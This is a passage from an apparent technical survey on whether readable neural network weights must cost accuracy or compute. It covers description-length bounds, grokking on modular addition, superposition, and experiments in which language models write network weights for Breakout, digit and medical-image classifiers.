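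They also ran gradient descent from perfect weights on three of the languages, without the description-length penalty. On single brackets, the gap grew from 0.8% to 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2, but only to 1.0% with no penalty. This evidence is weaker because the training loss rose too, so the damage wasn't overfitting, and because they tried only one penalty strength. A milder penalty might have done much less harm.

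Even a good penalty can favour a network that is too simple. On the task with two kinds of brackets, the description-length penalty led to a network of 327 bits instead of the golden one of 579 bits, and the smaller network did 2% worse on the test. With limited data, the shortest description that fits reasonably well may leave out part of the rule.

L1 and L2 do badly here because the size of a weight has little to do with how much information it holds. A tiny weight adds almost nothing to either penalty, even if its digits store a long text. On single brackets, the networks took 753 bits with L1 and 1,140 with L2, compared with 113 with the description-length penalty. Counting nonzero weights also misses some of the information, because their positions can store it even if they all have the same value. There are about 2^7,000 ways to place 1,000 nonzero weights among 50,000 positions, enough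 to store about 880 characters of text.

### Small weights and short programs

These results are awkward for standard practice, since developers nearly always train large networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each step and works much like an L2 penalty. But under certain conditions, small weights do mean a short description. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves this for a quantity that theorists have long treated as the ideal measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) of a function f is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Among all networks that compute f, take the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Then

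$$\min \frac{\sum_i \theta_i^2}{\delta^2} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

where θ stands for the weights, δ is the smallest step between weight values, and ~ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows. The result depends on several conditions:

- The network is looped, meaning that it applies the same layers again and again, and its working memory can grow. This lets it run any program.
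- Every weight is a whole-number multiple of δ, within fixed limits.
- The result concerns very complex functions, in the limit.
- It describes the smallest possible weights, and no one has shown that training finds them.

The fixed step removes the conflict with Abudy and colleagues, because the weights now have too few digits to hide information in and every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to the left-hand side. The proof turns a network into a program by listing its nonzero weights and their positions, each of which takes a logarithmic number of bits. It also turns a program into a network by storing the program's bits in the pattern of zero and nonzero entries of a large matrix, then adding circuits to read the matrix and run the program. As programs get longer, the reading circuit grows, but its size becomes negligible compared with the number of nonzero entries in the matrix.

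The limit is still far off for a program of a million bits, where the formula gives about 50,000 but Musat's construction needs about 375,000 nonzero entries for the matrix alone. The theorem is therefore a reason to expect weight decay to favour simple functions in principle, but it can't predict what happens in a particular network. Musat also examined whether networks with independently random weights tend to compute functions with short programs, and the partial results were negative. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) studied training objectives that measure description length directly. It showed that for transformers (the usual design for language models), some of these objectives lead to the best possible compression of any data set, up to an additive constant, as the limits on computing resources are relaxed. But such objectives may be hard to minimise in practice.

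### Modular addition: from memorising to a rule

The best-understood example of weight decay leading to a simple solution is modular addition, or addition on a clock face. On a clock with p = 113 hours, 100 + 20 is 7. The network takes two numbers a and b as input and must output c = a + b on this clock. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which about 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs are used for training and the other 8,939 for testing.

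The network soon gets every training pair right but still fails on the test pairs, so it has memorised the answers. If training continues with weight decay, test accuracy rises to nearly 100% long after training accuracy has stopped improving. Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

The bound differs greatly between the two solutions. A table of 3,830 answers takes about 26,000 bits, which is too many for the bound to be useful. The rule written as code, (a+b)%113, has nine characters and takes 72 bits. If someone can show that the network computes exactly this expression, the tighter bound applies, and the network's error rate is at most 1.4%.

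Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer does it. The network turns each number into an angle and adds by rotating around a circle, in the following steps:

1. For a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, it represents a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/p, and does the same for b.
2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a+b)/p, using the school formula cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its counterpart for sines.
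3. It gives each possible answer c a score, the sum over the chosen k of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), and outputs the c with the highest score.

At the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every cosine equals 1, its maximum. At any wrong answer, every cosine is less than 1, because p is prime and so k(a+b−c)/p is never a whole number. The sum therefore peaks at the right answer. A single frequency would be enough in theory, but the peak would be very flat. With p = 113 and k = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. Adding more frequencies separates the scores, because an answer that scores well at one frequency tends to score badly at others. A clock with only seven hours illustrates this.

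| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 6 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 or 5 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

None of this is visible in the raw weights. Suppose the weights from the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to some unit follow a cosine with k = 41. They are proportional to 1.00, −0.65, −0.15, 0.85 and −0.95, which looks like noise, and a real unit may mix several such waves. A Fourier transform measures how much of each frequency a list of numbers contains. For all 113 of these weights, it gives a single spike at 41. The weights are sparse only after the transform, so counting the nonzero raw weights would miss the pattern.

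Nanda and colleagues confirmed the account by switching off parts of the computation, one frequency at a time. They could then follow the rule's development through three phases of training. The network first memorises the training data. The trigonometric circuit then grows gradually, while test accuracy remains poor. In the last phase, which they call cleanup, the memorised part disappears. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), test accuracy jumps during cleanup because the memorised answers had been masking a rule the network had already learned.

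*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the switch to the rule needing smaller weights than the memorised table to produce equally confident outputs. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) finds that grokking tends to be faster when the training set contains a larger share of the pairs. This fits the explanation, because the table has to grow with every new example and the rule does not.

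This is good evidence that a preference for small weights can turn a network that memorises into one that generalises. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the trigonometric solution in a network that generates pictures of the answer, so the solution isn't limited to one design. But networks without attention (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions) can learn other algorithms for the same task. The task is also unusually favourable, because a very short rule covers every case.

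### Is it the right kind of simplicity?

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object that explanations like these rely on the authority of a different theory. Classical learning theory links good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, measured by how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data. In the newer explanations, the class is enormous and training picks a simple member of it. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical guarantee can hold for a small class even if every model in it is complicated, and they know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of individual models.

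*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates the problem with an unknown function on a 19-hour clock that takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which takes 0 to 0, but x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits all three observations and takes 0 to 9. The first function belongs to the class of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, and the second to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Both classes have only 361 members, so learning theory does not distinguish between them. Preferring the line requires a further assumption about which functions are likely.

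K belongs to an individual network but also depends on the code, so the description-length bound is not the missing theorem. Someone could pick a network with 50,000 random-looking weights and agree in advance to encode it as "1". Its description is then one bit long, and the square-root term for 60,000 examples is below 0.006, far better than for the sparse network in the table. But such a network would almost certainly have a terrible training error. The bound guarantees that training and test error are close, and for both to be low, the data must also suit the code. Sterkenburg and colleagues make this reply to the compression bounds, noting that the 2022 paper has to rely on the structure in real data, which is the assumption in question.

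The objection is right that simplicity alone can't explain why networks succeed, but a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that description length may still add something to the classical theory. They gave the training images random labels, and standard networks still fitted them almost perfectly. The class of networks is the same for real and random labels, so its flexibility can't explain why only the networks trained on real labels generalise.

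Description length can distinguish networks trained on real labels from those trained on random ones. A network gives each image one label, so the 2^K networks that K bits can describe fit at most 2^K labellings. There are 10^60,000 ways to label 60,000 images in ten classes, so nearly all random labellings need a network of about 199,000 bits or more. That puts the square-root term above 1, as it should be for random labels. Networks trained on real labels have been compressed into far fewer bits, using codes that were not tailored to those labels. This is an empirical finding about real data, and it could have turned out otherwise.

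Zhang and colleagues also switched off weight decay and other explicit pressures towards simplicity, and test accuracy fell only slightly. This is a problem for the view that such pressures are the main cause of generalisation. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) offer a possible explanation. They consider picking a network at random from all those that fit the training data, though nobody could do this in practice. If a small network of width w and depth d explains the data, a random large one of width W and depth D has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n, where n is the number of training examples, leaving out constants and logarithms. With w = 10, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, several times 300,000 examples would be enough for the large network to do well, though it has about ten million weights. A small network can be extended to a large one in a vast number of ways, so networks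 that compute nearly the same function as the small one outnumber those that fit the training data by luck.

On this account, no one needs to favour simple weights, and the network that generalises will usually have messy ones. The result still assumes that a small network explains the data. This assumption holds for the strings that Abudy and colleagues generated from short grammars, and for modular addition. It can fail elsewhere. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite Teney and colleagues, who found that the built-in bias of relu networks towards simple functions suits images but not, for example, tabular data. Small decision trees often do well on such data, as the credit example showed. A rule with sharp cut-offs is short when written as a tree but may be awkward for a relu network, so "simple" means something different for trees and relu networks.

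Ebtekar and colleagues try to make the choice of code less arbitrary. They propose measuring a description's length relative to everything the learner already has, such as its software and stored data. For example, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to describe the play to someone who has memorised it or knows where to find a copy. They prove that a predictor can beat their ideal learner only to the extent that the predictor already contains information about the data. The ideal learner cannot be computed, so it can only serve as a standard for judging methods. Under their proposal, the length of a description depends on who is reading it, as its readability also does.

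### Short descriptions that nobody can read

A complete, readable account of a small network is usually also a short description. If the account reproduces the network's outputs exactly, as (a+b)%113 does, the bound applies to it. But a short description need not be readable. The digit network of Li and colleagues is unreadable, yet it fits into 3.2 kilobytes. With 60,000 examples, its square-root term is just under 0.4, close to the 0.34 for 1,000 nonzero weights.

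The codes behind the best bounds for language models are even less helpful to a reader. Each is a long list of numbers that identify accepted batches of text. Recovering the network from this list requires repeating the student's training, which produces an ordinary dense network. Musat's construction is very sparse, and all its weights could be small whole numbers once divided by δ. But the positions of the nonzero weights encode the program, so a reader who examined each weight separately would learn nothing about what the network does.

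The modular addition network became readable only when Nanda and colleagues rewrote its weights in terms of waves, which mathematicians already understood. No one has comparable terms that cover the whole computation of a network that processes photographs or sentences. A penalty on description length can't provide those terms, and it is the same for a readable network and an unreadable one of equal length.

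## The view that readable weights must cost accuracy or compute

Restricting training to readable networks leaves fewer networks to choose from, which can make the result less accurate. But the restriction can also reduce overfitting and so improve accuracy on new data. A separate argument, from superposition, concerns how much a network can fit into a given number of units. It gives a stronger reason to think that readability requires giving up accuracy or using more compute.

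### Choosing from fewer networks

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) treats readability as a restriction on training. It doesn't try to define readability and assumes only that someone has marked some networks in a class as readable, without looking at the training data. The class contains networks as written down, not the functions they compute, so the XOR network that counts ones can be marked readable even if its scrambled version is not.

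The trained network's error on new data is then the sum of two parts:

$$\text{test error} = \underbrace{\text{error of the best network in the class}}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\text{how much worse the trained network is}}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Restricting the class to readable networks can't lower the approximation error, since the best readable network also belongs to the full class. Estimation error comes from overfitting, when training picks a network that fits the examples by luck. Estimation error is at most twice the largest gap between training and test error for any network in the class. A smaller class offers fewer chances of a lucky fit, so this bound can't rise.

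The amount of data largely determines which effect is larger. Suppose the best readable network gets 10% of cases wrong and the best network overall gets 5% wrong. Suppose also that estimation error is about √(C/n), where n is the number of examples and C measures how flexibly a class of networks can fit arbitrary labels. Let C be 10 for the readable networks and 1,000 for the full class.

| Training examples | Readable networks only | Full class |
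|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% + 3.2% = 13.2% | 5% + 31.6% = 36.6% |
| 324,000 | 10% + 0.6% = 10.6% | 5% + 5.6% = 10.6% |
| 10,000,000 | 10% + 0.1% = 10.1% | 5% + 1.0% = 6.0% |

With little data, insisting on readability improves accuracy a lot. With plenty of data, it costs four points.

Comparisons on real data are also mixed. On the FICO credit data, a readable model did at least as well as the other models. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research, in which random forests beat the main readable method by less than five percentage points on average. The same review cites a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off.

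When a task has no noise, the full class becomes more accurate than the readable networks with fewer examples. Estimation error can shrink like C/n instead of √(C/n) when the best network makes almost no errors. If the best network in the full class above made no errors, the class's total error at 10,000 examples would be about 10%, lower than the readable networks' 13.2%. This fits Semenova and colleagues' argument that noisy outcomes help simple models.

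Language models have so much training data that overfitting is a minor problem, so any loss of accuracy from making weights readable would be mostly approximation error. But there may be no loss. According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), the trade-off arises only when no accurate model is readable. The statistical argument can't establish whether a readable, accurate model exists, so it can't show that readability must reduce accuracy.

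Finding a readable model can still take more compute, even when an accurate one exists. Dziugaite and colleagues borrow a textbook example in which the readable models are rules with three alternatives, such as "(fever and rash) or (cough and not vaccinated) or (over 80 and confused)". When one such rule fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can reliably find it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same. Most computer scientists believe they are different.

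The task becomes easy if the answer may take another form. Any such rule is equivalent to a long list of conditions that must all hold, such as "fever or cough or over 80" and "fever or cough or confused". With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are at most 40³ = 64,000 such conditions. An algorithm can start with all of them and delete each one that fails on a positive example. The remaining list fits the data perfectly but may contain thousands of conditions. This method may also need more data, since the number of examples guaranteed to be enough grows with the cube of the number of inputs instead of in proportion to it.

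### Why networks share units

The argument from superposition starts with features, meaning properties of the input that are useful to a network, such as "this is French" or "this mentions a dog". Most features are absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a very small model to study what training does when there are more features than units. It compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h and then tries to recover the original:

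$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{relu}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance. With five features and two hidden units, a model trained on features that were always active stored the two most important ones and ignored the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the model stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

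The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit, which has no relu and so can be negative. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works it out for features that are either on or off. The unit stores f1 − f2. One output applies relu to this value to recover f1, and the other applies relu to its negative to recover f2. If each feature is independently on with probability p = 0.01, the possible inputs are as follows.

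| f1 | f2 | Hidden unit | Recovered f1 | Recovered f2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 98.01% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.99% |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01% |

Only the last row is wrong, and both features are wrong there, so the expected error is 2p², or 0.0002. A readable alternative would reserve the unit for f1 and ignore f2. It would be wrong whenever f2 is on, so its expected error is p, or 0.01, which is 50 times the error from sharing. In the version of Elhage and colleagues, where active features vary in strength, the errors are p²/3 with sharing and p/3 without it (if b is zero), a 100-fold difference. In both versions, the advantage of sharing grows as the features become rarer.

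The relu at the output is essential because without it, turning on f1 would produce a false −1 for f2. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best readout without a relu recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Sharing also has limits that no readout can overcome. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart, and the model recovers each one perfectly when it is active alone. But if all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the hidden units have the same values as when no feature is active.

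Elhage and colleagues also trained a network with 40 relu units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always active, each unit served a single feature, so its weights were easy to read. When each feature was active only one time in a thousand, every unit served many features. Elhage and colleagues note that language models know about people who come up in fewer than one in a million tokens, and the counting argument favours sharing most for features this rare. They expect that removing superposition from a large model is possible, but that "doing so will have a large performance cost."

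This expectation assumes a fixed number of units. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the real constraint is the amount of arithmetic. If a computer could skip every inactive unit without extra computation, splitting each shared unit into dedicated ones would add no arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this by running only a few blocks of units on each input.

*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) tested spreading a fixed number of nonzero weights over more units. Shi and colleagues report that each unit then mixed fewer features, and that accuracy rose on small logical tasks and several image classifiers improved. Splitting the units at random worked nearly as well as splitting them by design. So with the number of nonzero weights held fixed, a network can perform better when its features share units less.

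Some mixing of features within units also brings no benefit. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which some units ended up with several features even though the networks had enough units for every feature, because the random starting weights favoured it. It should be possible to remove that kind of mixing without losing accuracy or using more compute. Measurements on larger models conflict on whether mixing helps overall. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review, cites one group that improved performance by making units more mixed and another that found the opposite relationship.

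### Computing with shared units

So far, the shared units have mostly stored features. A network also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "French and about law", and this is much harder to do in a small space. If only a few features are active at once, the number that n units can store grows exponentially with n, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that are nearly at right angles. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that the number of features n units can compute is far smaller, at most about n²/log n. Their argument counts bits:

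1. Take a task with m outputs, each of which reports whether a particular pair of input features is on. This is the logical operation AND.
2. Listing the same m pairs in a different order gives a different task. There are m! orders, and a network design that can handle all of them needs different weights for each.
3. Telling m! sets of weights apart takes at least log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m log₂ m.
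4. A layer that connects n units to n units has n² weights. At a fixed number of bits per weight, it holds on the order of n² bits.
5. So m log m can't be much larger than n², which means that m is at most about n²/log n.

For 1,000 units, this is about 100,000 features, ignoring constant factors. A network with one feature per unit would compute only 1,000. The bound applies to a design that must handle every version of the task, and a network built for one version may do better.

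Measured in bits, a readable layer is close to the best possible, so the apparent hundredfold advantage of unreadable networks depends on what one counts. The unit relu(x1 + x2 − 1) computes one AND, as h2 did in the XOR network, and is easy to read. To compute 100,000 ANDs of pairs drawn from 1,000 input features, a readable layer needs 100,000 such units, each with two incoming weights. Recording which two inputs each unit uses takes about 20 bits, or 2 million bits in total. Any design that can handle every list of 100,000 pairs needs at least about 1.9 million bits.

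Written out as a full table, the readable layer has 100 million weights, of which only 200,000 are nonzero. Hardware that multiplies every entry, including the zeros, does a hundred times as much work as it would for a layer of 1,000 by 1,000. For tasks like this one, the readable network contains hardly any more information, but it needs more compute because computers handle sparse tables badly.

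It is also unclear how close real networks come to the theoretical limit. Adler and Shavit describe a network that nearly reaches it, but only when at most two input features are active at once. Allowing v active features requires a network larger by a factor of about v × 2^v × log m. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses a different construction, in which each unit receives a random subset of the inputs and turns on when at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the units that receive both inputs in a pair estimates the AND of that pair. Shi and colleagues note that the number of units grows with the eighth power of log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that factor alone is about 25 billion.

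Training does not always find such solutions, either. Shi and colleagues recount a dispute about a network with 50 relu units that had to apply relu separately to 100 rarely active inputs. Its loss was lower than if it had handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the others, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had units. Bhagat and colleagues then found that the set-up had mixed small amounts of the inputs into one another's targets, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

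Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim retrained the network on the clean task. With the usual squared error, it handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. It shared units among all 100 inputs only when the loss penalized large errors more heavily, for example by raising errors to the fourth power. Each input then used five to seven units, and each unit handled ten to twelve inputs. The task is small and artificial, but the result is a good reason not to assume that every efficient network computes in superposition.

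### Counting the helpful connections in a trained model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) tried to undo superposition in a real network. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights on English text and code. To replace its mixed hidden units with more readable features, they trained a transcoder, a wider network that imitates a layer while keeping few of its own units active. They then calculated how strongly every token, text position and feature affects the other parts of the model and the next-token prediction. This turned the 2.9 million weights into about 331 million connections.

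The connections are so numerous because the original model never stores them separately. Its 4,096 different tokens give 16.8 million direct connections from the current token to the next one. These all pass through a channel of 256 numbers and are determined by about 2.1 million weights, so adjusting one connection disturbs others. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" is to "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection does little harm because other parts of the network outweigh it.

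Turner and colleagues removed connections one at a time and measured whether the loss rose, to see which ones help. In a random sample of 7,765 connections, 47.6% helped on average. The share is still tens of percent if one counts only connections whose benefit was statistically clear. That amounts to tens of millions of connections, many times the number of weights in the original network.

Many of the connections help only a little. Turner and colleagues also ranked all the connections by how much they affect the model's outputs, kept only the top ones, and measured how much worse the model performed. The original model's loss is about 3.3.

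| Share of connections kept | Number | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | severe |

When the readable version is about as large as the original network, it performs badly. Choosing more carefully which connections to keep might help, since by one estimate 2.43% of them account for 90% of the total benefit. But that is still 8 million connections, nearly three times the number of weights in the original network, and removing all the others at once might do more damage than measurements of individual connections suggest.

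This is the best direct evidence that a dense network can do the work of a much larger sparse one, but it comes from a single tiny model and one way of describing it. The transcoder's features were imperfect, and some still mixed several meanings. Turner and colleagues suspect that the description is the main problem. If the features included groups of tokens, such as languages or parts of speech, one connection between two groups might replace thousands between individual tokens.

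### A vocabulary that doesn't fit the data

Any penalty for unreadable weights favors some way of representing the data, such as with few nonzero weights, few active units, or units that match concepts people already have. Critics of such penalties argue that nobody knows in advance which representation suits the data, and that training works well partly because it lets a network develop its own. They say a weak penalty barely changes the representation the network develops, while a strong one forces it into a representation that fits the data badly, so it becomes less accurate or needs more compute.

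In the modular addition network, for example, a unit that follows a single wave has about 113 nonzero input weights, while a unit that responds to only one number has one. A penalty on nonzero weights therefore favours units suited to a lookup table over units suited to the rule.

The reply to the critics is that this tradeoff comes from describing the weights in the wrong terms, not from readability itself. If the weights are described as waves, a unit that follows a single wave needs only two numbers, the amounts of cosine and sine at its frequency. A penalty on the number of waves would be very small for the rule and large for the lookup table, because a unit that responds to one number contains every frequency. Such a penalty might even speed up training.

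Researchers need not find the right features in one step. The assumption that few features are active at once is crude, yet Turner and colleagues report that connections between features found this way are generally easier to read than connections between the original units. This suggests that a set of features can be useful before it is almost exactly right.

But the right vocabulary may be unfamiliar. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that language models represent days of the week and months of the year as circles in two dimensions. A vocabulary with one direction per feature would break each circle into pieces. Elhage and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on chemical structures for which people have no concept yet. A reader would have to learn those concepts first to understand the weights.

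In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that if a network can use only a few active features at a time, almost any large fixed set of nearly perpendicular directions will lead to readable features. On several tests of readability, their models matched or beat ordinary models whose features were recovered after training, but they took an estimated 8 to 14 times as much compute to train as ordinary models of similar ability. If their directions had been the right vocabulary in the sense of the reply, the models should have needed almost no extra compute.

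## Which tasks have a network that is both simple and accurate

When a short program solves a task, a small, readable network usually can too, because someone can turn each step of the program into a few units and weights. Modular addition is one such task, since a network can do it by rotating around a circle. As far as anyone knows, recognising what is in a photograph is not, because although people do it easily, nobody can write down a short rule that reliably gets from pixels to the right answer.

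A technique that appeared in November 2026, which Takehi and colleagues at MIT call weight-space programming, makes this contrast easier to measure. They asked OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of small networks instead of training them. Written networks tend to be readable because the writer has to decide what each unit is for before choosing its weights. Their accuracy is a rough lower limit on how accurate a readable network can be, since a better writer might produce a more accurate one.

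### Breakout, which a short program can play

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to keep a ball in play as it bounces around and knocks out bricks. To play well, the player only needs to work out where the ball will come down and put the paddle there. Takehi and colleagues used a miniature version on a ten-by-ten grid. Astra read the game's source code and wrote all 20,486 weights of a network in a single reply, without running any code. The network scored 517.

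In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra's three new networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To check whether Astra was reproducing a network from its training data, they also asked it for networks for mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, which existed nowhere else. Those networks averaged 515, while a network for ordinary Breakout scored 0.5 and 0.0 on the altered games.

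Only 815 of the original network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first hidden layer do anything. Two of them track which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column where it will land, including after a bounce off a side wall, and the second hidden layer moves the paddle towards that column. The weights into the second layer range from the hundreds up to 1,000, so its units are always fully on or fully off, like conditions in a program. The bricks have no effect on the network's moves.

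Goworek and colleagues then checked whether the weights alone were enough to recover the program. They gave the weights, the layout of the network and the rules of the game to two language models, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and told them not to run the network or simulate the game. Within a few minutes, each had written a Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the team tested. This is about as strong as evidence for a faithful account gets, since the two models had to work out the rule without seeing a single one of the network's moves. (The ban on running the network was only an instruction, but a later check found no breach.)

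The same two models also recovered exact programs from written Breakout networks that scored 336, 14 and 1. A network can therefore be perfectly readable and still play terribly.

The written network plays well, but it probably isn't better than the best trained network. In the original report, Takehi and colleagues trained a network of the same shape for 500 million steps with PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error, and it scored only 25, less than the written network. Goworek and colleagues think this baseline is weak. They cite another team whose carefully tuned PPO reached about 679 on the same game, although that team may have counted scores differently. Ordinary Python programs also did better than written networks for every language model tested.

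### What it takes to turn a program into weights

The Breakout result extends to many other tasks for which a method is known. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write small transformers for 13 such tasks, including sorting and multiplication. Unlike Astra in the Breakout experiment, Claude could test and revise each attempt, but it wasn't allowed to train anything. It wrote two networks for each task, and all 26 got every one of 2,000 new examples right. The smallest networks that were perfect on the examples used for feedback had a median of 166 weights.

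One of the tasks was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers A and B. Euclid's old method replaces the pair with |A − B| and the smaller of the two, again and again, until one number is zero. A network can do each replacement with three relu units, for example like this:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{relu}(A - B), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{relu}(B - A), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{relu}(A)$$

$$\text{new } A = h_1 + h_2, \qquad \text{new } B = h_3 - h_1$$

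The pair (12, 18) becomes (6, 12), then (6, 6), (0, 6) and (6, 0), after which nothing changes, so the answer is 6. The network of Mehta and colleagues repeats a block of three units 1,000 times, which is enough for any pair of numbers up to 999 but not for 5,000 and 1. A reader can find this limit in the weights, but testing the network on three-digit numbers would never reveal it.

Mehta and colleagues also tested readability. A language model described each finished network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session of the model rebuilt the network from the description alone. All the rebuilt networks for the 13 tasks were perfect again, and they were typically 1.7 times as large as the originals. Networks that the model built without a description were about 2,000 times as large, so the descriptions did convey the design. However, the readers were language models, and the descriptions mostly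 named textbook methods.

A short program doesn't always fit easily into a particular network. Lehmann (2026) tested this in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* with 20 unpublished families of puzzle games. Language models read each game's source code and wrote either a Python player or the 57,289 weights of a network with a fixed layout. On levels the language models had not seen, the Python players written by the four strongest solved 97% to 100% of the episodes, but the best language model's networks solved only 56%. When the language models could also choose the network's layout, the four strongest reached 68% to 90%. In these networks, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two.

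Training did not find these solutions. Lehmann trained the fixed network on the levels the writers had seen, and it solved at most 11% of the episodes on new levels. The writers had an advantage in this comparison, because they had read the rules and the trained network had only a few levels to learn from. But the best writer's layouts, trained from random weights, solved only 1%, even though good weights for those layouts existed. So a task can have a simple, accurate network that ordinary training is very unlikely to find.

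### Handwritten digits, which have no known program

To see what happens without a program, Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for a network that recognises MNIST digits. As with Breakout, Astra had one reply, no tools and no access to the images. The network had two hidden layers of 32 units.

| Digit classifier | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Networks written by Astra (average of three) | 49.6% |
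| Nearest average image | 82.0% |
| Trained network of the same shape as the written ones | 96.7% |

The networks Astra wrote were far more accurate than guessing, which gets about 10%. Astra gave them detectors for strokes, loops and regions of ink, then matched the results against several hand-drawn versions of each digit. The networks recognised 74% to 86% of the 0s and 1s but only 17% to 23% of the 9s. Astra also wrote networks for digits turned by 90 degrees. These were equally accurate on the turned digits (49.4%), so Astra wasn't copying a known digit network.

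The rule in the middle row averages all the training images of each digit and assigns a new image to the digit with the nearest average. It is as readable as Astra's design, and simpler. Much of the gap between 49.6% and 82.0% therefore comes from the lack of data rather than readability. The gap between 82.0% and 96.7% is more interesting because both methods use the training images.

Medical images gave a similar result. Lindholz, Ruppel and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Medical Imaging*, asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to write classifiers for six public sets of X-ray, ultrasound and CT images. Medical textbooks describe what to look for, but no program turns pixels into a diagnosis. AUC is the chance that a network scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5. The networks written by Opus averaged 0.72, and those written by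 Astra averaged 0.71. The same small network averaged 0.83 after training on 256 labelled images and 0.89 after training on the full sets.

Even when a network has a simple layout, its trained weights can still be hard to read. Lindholz and colleagues chose a network with only one layer of image filters, so that every weight stood for something definite, such as how much a dark spot in one region counts towards one diagnosis. In the trained networks, no weight was zero, nearly every weight had a different value, and the filters were smooth mixtures. In the networks that Opus wrote, 22% to 94% of the weights were zero, the rest took a few round values such as 0.25 and 0.5, and the filters were textbook edge detectors.

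A readable rule can also be wrong. On a seventh task, telling which way a uterus bends in a scan, Astra's networks scored an AUC of 0.14, meaning they ranked most pairs of cases the wrong way round. Astra had applied the textbook definition literally, comparing the upper part of the image with a lower part that was supposed to contain the cervical canal, but the images were laid out differently. Lindholz and colleagues could trace the error to the lower three rows of the network's grid.

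Raw pixels were an even greater obstacle with everyday photographs. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) report that networks written by Opus classified only 21% to 28% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Goworek and colleagues' explanation for Breakout fits here too: its input is a grid of zeros and ones that mark the ball and the paddle, so a writer can say what each weight is for, which isn't possible with individual pixels in a photograph.

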